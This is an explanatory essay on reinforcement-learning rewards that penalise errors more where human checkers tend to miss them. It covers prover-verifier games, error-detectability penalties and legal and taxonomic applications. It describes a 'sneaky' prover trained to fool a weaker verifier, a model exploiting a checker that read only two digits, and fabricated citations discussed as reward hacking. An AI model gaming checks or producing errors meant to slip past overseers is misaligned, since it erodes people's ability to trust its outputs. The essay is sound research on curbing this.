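Most rewards for searching or abstaining penalise all wrong answers to a question equally, whether any reader would notice the error or only a specialist could find it. Errors that go unnoticed usually do more harm, so if training can't remove every error, it could at least concentrate on those that human checkers miss. Researchers have tried rewarding solutions that a weaker checker can follow and, more recently, penalising wrong answers more heavily on questions where people tend to overlook mistakes.

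### Convincing a weaker checker

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) begins with a model from the GPT-4 family that was trained on school mathematics and rewarded only for correct answers. The model's accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), contractors given 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many mistakes judging these solutions as judging those of a less heavily trained model.

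The researchers then trained two models against each other. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was right. A much larger model, the prover, earned rewards for solutions that convinced the verifier. Those solutions had to be correct when the prover was in its "helpful" role and wrong when it was in its "sneaky" role. The researchers added the sneaky solutions to the verifier's next round of training, so it learned to catch errors it had missed before.

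After several rounds, the contractors judged the helpful solutions about as accurately as those the model wrote before this training. But the model's accuracy improved only about half as much as when the researchers rewarded correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax".

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the legibility tax at 60% accuracy against 80%. They avoid it by training one model to solve problems and a second to rewrite the solutions in a checkable form. The rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the originals and 22.3% for a model trained roughly as in the 2024 study. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

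A checker can assess a solution to a school maths problem from the solution alone, but needs other information to check a species name, however clearly a model presents it. The method also requires known answers for training, and Kirchner and colleagues expect it to be less relevant where those answers are too expensive to collect.

### Obvious and elusive errors

Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, measured which errors people miss and used the results in the training reward. Their dataset has 2,728 items, each pairing a picture with a question. To measure how easily people catch each error, they asked 65 volunteers whether statements matched their pictures. Five people judged each statement. Each had 20 seconds, and not answering in time counted as a mistake.

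Five people judged each item. An error is obvious if at least four of them caught it and elusive if two or fewer did. If three caught it, the error is elusive when the group's median response time exceeded 12 seconds, and otherwise falls into neither category. The dataset has 1,114 items with obvious errors, 715 with elusive errors and 899 with none. The error-free items discourage a model from rejecting everything.

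Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, distinguished errors that people catch easily from elusive ones, using 40 volunteers and a 15-second limit. Shown a picture of a boat under a cloudy sky, people easily rejected the claim that the sky was cloudless, but only one in five rejected the claim that the boat was made of wood. The median response to the claim about wood took 2.3 seconds, so most people can hardly have looked for evidence against it. Some elusive errors are therefore ones that people don't think to check, rather than ones that take a lot of work to check.

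Five judgements also give only a rough label. An error that half of all people would catch has a 19% chance of being labelled "obvious", because at least four of five volunteers catch it, and a 50% chance of being labelled "elusive", because at most two do.

### A penalty that depends on the question

In Pang and colleagues' reward, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns

*−k · (1 − a)*

where *k* sets the strength of the penalty. With *k* = 1, a wrong answer scores −0.2 on a question with *a* = 0.8, and −0.8 on one with *a* = 0.2. The difference between a right and a wrong answer is 1.2 points on the easily checked question and 1.8 on the other, so training pushes one and a half times as hard towards the right answer where people are poor checkers. Dividing rewards by their spread would cancel this difference, so the researchers left that step out, as Yang and colleagues did.

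In the earlier arithmetic on when a check is worth doing, *a* is an estimate of *d*, the share of false claims that a check catches. If every missed error does the same harm, the penalty is then proportional to the expected loss from errors the checker misses. It does not include *c*, the cost of the check.

The researchers let software adjust *k* during training to meet a "risk budget". Risk is the model's error rate, with each error weighted by 1 − *a*. A model that got half its answers wrong would have a risk of 0.4 on questions with *a* = 0.2, but 0.1 on questions with *a* = 0.8. The software raised *k* when the recent average risk was above the budget and lowered it when the average was below. On the validation questions, a budget of 0.1 worked better than a budget of zero.

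The software discards questions that a model always gets right or always gets wrong, because the model learns nothing from them. It measures risk before discarding them so that the measurement includes the elusive questions that the model never answers correctly.

The penalty depends on the question, so every wrong answer to the same question loses the same amount. If most people overlooked the false claim about the wooden boat, a model asked what the boat is made of would lose as much for "chocolate" as for "wood". The model therefore never gains by making a glaring error instead of a subtle one. The reward can only make it more accurate on questions where people are likely to miss a mistake. Abstaining earns no credit either, since an unnecessary refusal counts as a wrong answer.

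### Results on three models

The table shows accuracy on all the test questions and on the elusive ones. "Fixed weights" is a simpler version that keeps the extra weight on elusive questions constant. The researchers report two settings for it, and the table gives the one with the higher overall accuracy for each model.

| Training | Qwen 3B, all | Qwen 3B, elusive | Qwen 7B, all | Qwen 7B, elusive | LLaVA 8B, all | LLaVA 8B, elusive |
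|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 57.5% | 27.9% | 66.9% | 37.9% | 60.7% | 32.7% |
| Accuracy only | 70.0% | 44.5% | 77.8% | 58.9% | 77.3% | 56.8% |
| Fixed weights | 73.6% | 50.7% | 78.8% | 60.7% | 78.5% | 63.8% |
| Adjustable penalty | 72.8% | 54.2% | 78.3% | 64.7% | 79.0% | 65.1% |

Compared with accuracy-only training, the adjustable penalty raised accuracy on elusive items by 5.78 to 9.72 percentage points, and overall accuracy rose slightly. On the two Qwen models, fixed weights gave the best overall accuracy, by 0.9 and 0.5 points, but the adjustable penalty did 3.5 and 4.1 points better on elusive items. The adjustable penalty is the better choice for these models if people will catch most of the additional obvious errors.

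The 715 elusive items had to cover training, validation and testing, so these gains probably amount to around ten test questions per model. But all three models improved, and the reward also helped when used with two other reinforcement learning algorithms. Scores on general tests of picture understanding did not fall.

### Whether people catch the remaining errors

Pang and colleagues tested whether people could spot the errors that remained. They had three versions of the LLaVA model describe the same pictures, telling each version to do so "boldly" and to guess at unclear details, which produces more errors than ordinary use. They picked 100 erroneous sentences from each version. Ten people judged whether each sentence matched its picture, without knowing which version had written it.

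| Version of LLaVA 8B | Errors detected | Average time per judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | 70.0% | 12.39 seconds |
| Accuracy-only training | 60.0% | 13.15 seconds |
| Adjustable penalty | 77.2% | 11.84 seconds |

Accuracy-only training raised the false approval rate from 30% to 40%, much as Wen and colleagues found for RLHF, while the adjustable penalty lowered it to about 23%. If these rates applied to the test questions, people would miss about 12 errors per 100 answers from the released model, 9 after accuracy-only training and 5 after training with the adjustable penalty. Accuracy-only training would still leave fewer undetected errors than the released model because the drop in total errors would outweigh the rise in the false approval rate.

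The false approval rate was higher after accuracy-only training because that training removed a larger share of the obvious errors than of the elusive ones, so the remaining errors were harder to spot. The same reasoning doesn't explain why the adjustable penalty did better than the released model. On a test with equal numbers of obvious and elusive questions, about 59% of the released model's errors would be on elusive questions, compared with 69% after accuracy-only training and 66% with the adjustable penalty. By that measure, errors made with the adjustable penalty should have been harder to catch than the released model's.

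Perhaps the training changed free descriptions in ways the test questions don't measure. The result may also partly reflect chance or the researchers' choice of sentences, since they picked the errors by hand from one model's descriptions. The detection rates exclude the correct sentences, which were only about one in eleven, so they don't show how often people rejected true statements. There is considerably stronger evidence that the method improves accuracy on elusive questions than that it makes the remaining errors easier to see.

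### What law or taxonomy would need

The experiment used small models and pictures, and lay volunteers spent only seconds checking, with everything they needed on the screen. Given 20 seconds and no outside sources, they would probably accept an invented beetle, court case or software package about equally often, even though these differ in how much work they take to check. A version for law or taxonomy would have to measure what checkers catch with their usual tools and time, and how long they spend.

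One way to do this is to set the penalty for a wrong answer at *c* + (1 − *d*) · *L*, the time the check takes plus the expected loss from missing the error. In the hypothetical figures below, a right answer is worth one hour of work and a missed error loses 20 hours. The last column gives the confidence above which answering has a higher expected score than abstaining, which scores 0.

| Error | Time to check | Share caught | Penalty based on 1 − *d* alone | Penalty including time | Confidence needed |
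|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 1 minute | 99% | 0.01 | 0.2 | 18% |
| Misstated holding | 1 hour | 80% | 0.20 | 5 | 83% |
| Invented beetle | 8 hours | 90% | 0.10 | 10 | 91% |

A penalty like Pang and colleagues' would be twice as large for the misstated holding as for the beetle, because checkers miss the misstated holding twice as often. Adding the time reverses the order, making the penalty larger for the beetle. These figures assume that somebody checks; if nobody does, each error wastes the full 20 hours.

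Estimating the checking time for each question individually is impractical. Judging every item in Pang and colleagues' dataset five times, at 20 seconds per judgement, takes at most 76 hours. If each check took one working day, the same design would take about 62 years. Developers could instead estimate checking time by category, such as bacterial names, plant names in digitised journals and plant names in undigitised ones. Thirty timed checks in each of ten categories would take 300 days of specialist work, which several institutions could share.

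Ground truth is the harder problem, because a penalty works only on errors that the scoring detects. Pang and colleagues had a reviewed answer for every question. In law, indexes can supply some of the ground truth. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) has about 24,000 test items on citations, built from 1,000 real American court opinions. Taxonomy is more difficult, even for well-known species. The green treefrog was *Hyla cinerea* until 2016 and is now *Dryophytes cinereus*. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) counts 75,315 names in its reference database that have two or more accepted equivalents. A reward that recognised only one of the equivalents could impose its heaviest penalties on correct answers.

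Specialists might not have to check every training answer. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that when an automatic checker accepts some wrong answers, no method that uses only its verdicts is guaranteed to reduce those errors without also losing correct answers, so someone has to supply further information about which answers are right. In their experiment, a small model had to replace a series of digits, but the checker looked only at the last two. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When training also used the true verdict on a quarter of the accepted answers, the share of correct answers rose to 95.2%. However, the model was exploiting a single trick, so each audit helped to correct the other errors too, whereas learning that one beetle is invented gives little information about whether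 the next one is.

Nobody appears to have trained a model with penalties based on how much effort a specialist needs to check a claim, although several 2026 papers cover parts of the problem. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, argues that most training pipelines don't check citations because checking is too expensive. In tests on 15 openly downloadable models, asking for citations increased fabrication far more in models that were trained further after learning to predict text than in models that were not. Naboulsi did not change any model's reward, and concedes that ordinary instruction-following could explain the result.

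Some rewards for legal models check only form. One component of the reward in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) gives a point for correctly formatted statute citations, so an invented statute could earn it too. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) rewarded a model for citations, legal jargon and length to show what goes wrong. All 12 case names they extracted from its answers passed a test of form, though some may not be real. They recommend counting only citations that appear in a case database, which would not catch misstated holdings. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes translating law into a formal language so that a program can check a model's conclusions, which would make ground truth much easier to obtain wherever the translation is sound.

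In biology, *DeepTaxon* (2026) gives every correct species decision the same reward and concentrates on examples that are hard for the model, whether or not they are hard for people. *TaxonRL* (von Klinski and Schall, 2026) comes closer to providing the data that Pang and colleagues' method requires. It trains a model to judge whether two photographs show the same species of bird, and reports how accurate people are on each type of pair. People were right on 40% of pairs from the same species and on all pairs of only distantly related birds. The reward did not use these figures, but they could serve as rough values of *a*. That would extend the method to species identification, though the figures measure how well people can judge photographs, not how much effort it takes to trace a name.
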